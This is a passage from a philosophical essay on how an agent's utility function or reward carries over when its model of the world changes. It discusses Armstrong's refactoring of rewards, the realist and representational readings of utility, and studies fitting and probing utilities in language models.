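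The two are connected by a map q, which takes some of the new environments, E₀*, to old ones and reaches every old environment. The new model counts as a refinement if its probabilities, translated through q, are at least as good as the old ones by some standard of accuracy and simplicity. (Armstrong's refinements can add environments with no old counterpart, so they include more than the division of old propositions.)

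Now suppose the agent has a reward function R on the old environments. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new ones such that

R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every e in E₀*.

Armstrong states this condition for every e in E*, but q may have no value outside E₀*. Where a new environment has no old counterpart, the equation does not determine the value of R*, so there are usually many refactorings. Armstrong calls a refactoring natural if it is simple or natural enough in terms of the new features. If R does not have exactly one natural refactoring, the change of model splinters R.

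The Newtonian agent that wants a probe with a mass of 1 kg fits this definition well. Its old environments are those with slow probes, whose rest mass and relativistic mass are practically equal. For fast probes, "a rest mass of 1 kg" and "a relativistic mass of 1 kg" are both simple ways to extend the goal, so the goal splinters. "A rest mass of 1 kg, except for fast probes launched on Tuesdays" also agrees with the old goal about slow probes, and only the requirement of naturalness excludes it. But Armstrong does not define naturalness, so someone has to supply it, as with Colthurst's meta-preferences.

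The definition is also too strict in one respect. On Colthurst's line, every refactoring must give positions 40 to 49 the same reward. This requirement produces the staircase that Colthurst objected to and rules out the smoother function x/10.

Like de Blanc's procedure, Armstrong's formalism doesn't depend on what the features are called. Temperature and the frequency of a light wave are both positive numbers, and their relations to other features distinguish them. For example, a feature that the gas laws link to pressure and volume is probably temperature. Armstrong's *Generalised models* (2021) builds on this idea. If a relation between the possible worlds of two models fits both models' probabilities, we can construct a third model that contains the features of both. This would supply the credences an agent needs to link its old propositions to its new physics. However, more than one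 relation may fit, as with the lamp in the sealed box if it is as likely to be on as off.

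## Whether a utility function is something in the agent or a summary of its preferences

Every procedure for translating a utility function assumes that the agent has one. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether agents ever do. On the realist reading, a utility function measures the strength of the agent's desires, which helps cause its choices. On the representational reading, the agent has only preferences, and a utility function is a compact way to describe them if they are coherent. An ontological crisis can therefore leave the agent desiring something that its new model of the world doesn't contain if the realist reading is right, but can only make a description of its preferences out of date if the representational reading is right.

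### Two descriptions of the same preferences

Both sides can accept that a coherent agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, says they disagree about what explains what. Realists think the agent prefers the act because of its credences and desires. Constructivists, Elliott's term for defenders of the representational reading, think we assign credences and utilities to the agent because of what it prefers. The philosopher Patrick Maher took the constructivist view and described such assignments as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences".

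The disagreement matters because, as with the football fan, different credences and utilities can produce the same preferences. This happens even in a theory like Savage's if we let the value of an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs. Here are two descriptions of someone deciding whether to take the bus:

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heavy traffic | 0.5 | 0.8 |
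| Credence in light traffic | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bus in heavy traffic | −2 | −1.25 |
| Bus in light traffic | 1 | 2.5 |
| Walk in heavy traffic | −1 | −0.625 |
| Walk in light traffic | −1 | −2.5 |

In both columns, the expected utility is −0.5 for the bus and −1 for walking. A constructivist would say the columns are two notations for the same preferences, while a realist would say they describe two different people. One thinks heavy and light traffic are equally likely, and the other expects heavy traffic but cares more about what happens if it is light.

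Elliott is a realist, but accepts that some differences between the numbers mean nothing, like the difference between measuring in metres and in inches. We could write credences as powers of 10, multiply them where we usually add, and still describe the same mind. Roughly, Elliott's test is whether a fixed rule converts each number in one description into its counterpart in the other. The two columns fail this test because walking is worth −1 in both kinds of traffic in the first column, but −0.625 in heavy traffic and −2.5 in light traffic in the second. So on Elliott's view, the columns describe different minds with the same preferences.

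### From the theorem to the mind

Many decision theorists have hoped to explain what utility is with representation theorems like Savage's, which derive a probability function and a utility function from coherent preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that this can't work. A theorem can establish that an agent's preferences match those of some possible expected utility maximiser, but not that the agent is one. Similarly, we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one.

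They illustrate the gap with Sherlock Holmes, who begins as an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same P and U as before the blow, although they no longer describe what he believes and wants.

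Someone might object that such a mind is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection relies on an extra assumption connecting preferences to beliefs and desires, which must be either an empirical claim or a definition. As an empirical claim about people, it conflicts with the evidence. In an earlier draft, *Rejecting Representationalism*, they mention shoppers who will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. We could retreat to a claim about how people would be if their preferences were perfectly coherent, but we have no evidence about such people because nobody has met any.

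If we instead define utility as whatever the theorem assigns, the connection holds automatically. But then most people have no utilities, because their preferences violate the theorem's conditions. Anyone who does have utilities maximises expected utility by definition, so advising them to do so would be pointless.

None of this proves the realist reading. Meacham and Weisberg themselves think that credence and utility are rough notions inherited from everyday psychology, and that psychologists still have to find out what, if anything, these notions correspond to.

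A defender of the theorems could claim only that rational agents act as if they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this adds nothing to the conditions on preference that the theorems assume. It also permits too much. Suppose Jones wants above all to drink the glass of whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. His behaviour may match that of a maximiser who disapproves of drinking, so by the "as if" standard he has done nothing irrational.

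### Mental states and choices

The representational reading treats a utility function as a summary of preferences, which may themselves be real mental states. Economists often go further and take the behaviourist view that preferences, too, are just descriptions of choices. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version of this view in 2008, in which two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory.

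In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real. They argue that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories posit. Physicists, for example, believe in electrons, which nobody has directly observed, because their best theories posit them. Economists' best theories of choice all include things that play the roles of preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs exist.

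The argument is stronger for preferences than for utility functions. According to Meacham and Weisberg, several rivals of expected utility theory predict human choices better than it does. By Dietrich and List's standard, we should then believe in the quantities those rivals posit, which may not include the U of expected utility theory.

Dietrich and List also explain why the difference matters in practice, using an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the hosts' approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in particular company. We can't tell which from these choices alone. Dietrich and List argue that the explanations still differ, because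 they predict different answers if we ask the guest and perhaps different behaviour in other situations.

A change of ontology is one of those other situations. The two women who wanted water, one for drinking and one for a ceremony, could have made the same choices as long as all the water they came across was H₂O. Their choices differ only when someone offers them XYZ.

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) defends the behavioural reading without denying that people have minds. People choose out of habit, impulse or duty as well as by calculation, and researchers have successfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If preferences are just patterns of choice, the theory can cover all these cases without explaining what causes each choice.

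Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory are too specific to be mental states. In everyday life, we explain why someone picks up a mug by saying they want coffee. A decision theorist has to include everything relevant to the choice, for example that it is morning, the drinker is not running late, and there is enough left for a flatmate, and few people have an attitude to anything so detailed.

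If our desires are this coarse, a change of ontology may disturb them less than it disturbs a utility function on complete states. This favours Jeffrey's theory, which can assign a desirability to "I drink some coffee". But that desirability is an average over everything that might accompany the coffee, so it doesn't simply measure how strongly I want coffee.

The dispute continues. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, examines and rejects three defences of the behavioural view. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks the mentalistic reading is better for describing how agents choose, but that we need the behaviouristic one to say how they should choose.

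When an ontology changes, we can ask what the agent will want afterwards, which depends on how its mind works, and what it ought to want, which is a normative question. A theory of coherent choice provides little help with the normative question. Bradley says explicitly that such a theory only determines which patterns of belief, value and action are permissible, not which particular things to value.

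### If utility is a summary

On the representational reading, an agent that adopts a new ontology has one set of preferences before and another afterwards. If both are coherent, a utility function can summarize each. The old function is undefined on the new states, but it only ever described the old preferences, so nobody needs to translate it into the new one. An agent with no preferences among the new states still can't decide what to do, but the problem is its missing preferences rather than an undefined function.

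We can still ask whether the new preferences are faithful to the old ones. Suppose the agent in the corridor wants to stand at the right end, but starts walking to the left end once it discovers the fifth cell. The summary of its preferences was (0, 0, 0, 1) and is now (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Each correctly summarizes coherent preferences. To say that the agent has lost its goal, we have to match the old right end with the new one, and neither summary provides that match.

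Counting hypothetical choices as well as actual ones would not help a behaviourist here, because the agent may always have been disposed to walk left if it discovered a fifth cell.

Thoma concedes that our descriptions of an agent's options have to be consistent with what the agent believes about them, which brings the matching problem back. The woman in 1750 would walk past a well that a stranger said contained H₂O, but would drink from it after learning chemistry. Describing her option as "drink water" both times would make her choices contradictory, when she has only learned something, so we have to describe it as she understood it each time.

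Thoma regards this as a small concession because it brings in the agent's beliefs but not its desires. But the concession is large for an agent that changes its ontology. If the agent could not have understood the descriptions of any of its new options before the change, none of its new choices can conflict with its old ones, so it is consistent whatever it does. If some of the new options count as old ones, someone has to specify which new options those are.

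### If utility is a real quantity

On the realist reading, a desire can outlast the agent's belief in its object. This fits de Blanc's example of the woman who stops believing in God but still has her habits and her energy. The agent then has a real translation problem, because it has to attach the desire to something in its new ontology or give it up.

Realists can also make better sense of faithfulness. A new preference is faithful if it comes from the same desire and serves what that desire was for. We can use evidence beyond choices to find out what it was for. Long before anyone offered the two women XYZ, we could have asked them why they wanted water, and they would have given different answers. Dietrich and List argue that economists should be open to such evidence, including what people say about their reasons.

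But a desire can be real without having a definite object. Measuring how strongly the Newtonian agent wants a probe with a mass of 1 kg would not determine whether it should choose by rest mass or relativistic mass. Colthurst's agent never had a desire about positions 40 and 49, and the realist reading doesn't give it one. Realism explains why there is something to carry over, but doesn't guarantee a single right way to do it.

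### What "the same utility" means

Some translation methods carry over utility numbers as well as rankings. De Blanc's, for example, gives each new state a weighted average of old utilities. This makes sense only if the numbers represent more than the order of the states. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory they do, because changing the zero and unit preserves the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, even those relative sizes can change.

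This can make a rule for translating utilities ambiguous. The football fan's preferences fit two descriptions, one on which she thinks the match is even and one on which she is confident of winning. Suppose she has never heard of draws, and then learns that a match can end in one. We decide that a draw resembles a win and a defeat equally, so we give it the average of their desirabilities:

| | Win | Defeat | Win or defeat | Draw |
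|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the match is even | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| She is confident of winning | 0.67 | −2 | 0 | −0.67 |

We calculate the value of "win or defeat" from her own probabilities, assuming that learning about draws leaves their ratio unchanged. In the first row, she finds a draw exactly as good as a match that one side wins, but in the second she prefers the match with a winner. The two rows describe the same old preferences, and we applied the same rule to both, but we got different new preferences.

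A realist can say that one of the rows is correct. Elliott's test supports this if we extend it to Jeffrey's theory, because the same credence of 0.5 becomes 0.75 for a win and 0.25 for a defeat. But the realist can't tell from her preferences which row is correct, and so needs separate evidence about her beliefs, such as the ranking of propositions by confidence that Joyce adds. On the representational reading, neither row is more correct than the other, so the instruction "Give a draw the average utility of a win and a defeat" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a row.

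Other rules avoid this ambiguity. If we say that a draw is exactly as good as "win or defeat", we get 0 in both rows. The requirement that walking to the coast keep its value when the hiker divides it into two routes also avoids the ambiguity. It weights the desirabilities by her own credences, and these credences and the desirabilities change together when we switch from one description to another.

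We could also fix the numbers by convention. If three old propositions with different desirabilities carry over to the new ontology, at most one numerical representation of the new preferences gives all three their old numbers. With von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, two outcomes are enough. "The same utility" would then have a definite meaning, but only because we had already matched three propositions between the old and new ontologies and decided that their values had not changed.

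### Which reading the artifact claim needs

An artifact belongs to a description, not to the thing described. In the strong version of the artifact claim, no problem of carrying values over remains. This version fits best with the representational reading, because if utility is only part of our description of an agent, so is its failure to apply to new states.

However, on this reading it makes no difference whether we attach the numbers to states or to propositions. Savage's utility function is also just a summary, and an agent with suitable preferences about acts in its new ontology has a new utility function. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory then has no advantage over Savage's, and the question of faithfulness remains under both.

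The choice of formalism matters more on the realist reading. If people really desire things like warmth, and not complete states of the universe, a theory that attaches value only to complete states misdescribes them. It also implies crises that don't happen, such as a chess player losing the desire for checkmate after learning that tables have colours. The realist reading therefore supports the weak version of the artifact claim, since Jeffrey's theory has no states on which utility could be undefined. But it counts against the strong version, because a desire for a proposition can also lose its object. So a defender of the strong version needs the representational reading to make the translation problem disappear, and the realist reading to make propositions a better remedy than states.

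A designer who writes a goal into a machine adopts the realist reading for that machine, treating its utility function as something in the agent. De Blanc's temperature agent stores a formula, and its program uses the formula to choose actions. Wei Dai's robot crashes when it can no longer find any coins, so it has no new preferences that a utility function could summarise. Demski's agents have no utility function, but if someone built such an agent, its expectations about propositions would be as real as De Blanc's formula, because the agent would store them as prices.

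A stored goal can also differ from the best summary of what a machine does. Suppose someone crosses the motor wires of a simple robot whose stored goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. Its program keeps selecting "right", but the robot moves left. We could summarise its movements with a utility function that favours the left end. An engineer who trusted that summary would rewrite the goal, even though the fault is in the wiring.

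Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so whether it has one inside is an empirical question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and fitted a utility to each outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. The team also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity, and these predicted the fitted utilities better in larger models. On the representational reading, only the choices matter, and they are coherent enough for a utility function to summarize. On the realist reading, the probes matter more, but a successful probe shows only that a model contains information about its preferences, not that this information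 causes its choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a causal test. It fits a probe to two models' choices between tasks, then tests whether pushing a model's activity in the probe's direction changes its choices. If it does, the model has something closer to a real quantity that guides choice. Fitting utilities to a fixed list of outcomes can't show what happens when an ontology changes. A realist could teach a model that one of its concepts had split in two, and check which of the new concepts produced activity in the same direction. On the representational reading, one could only fit the utilities again.
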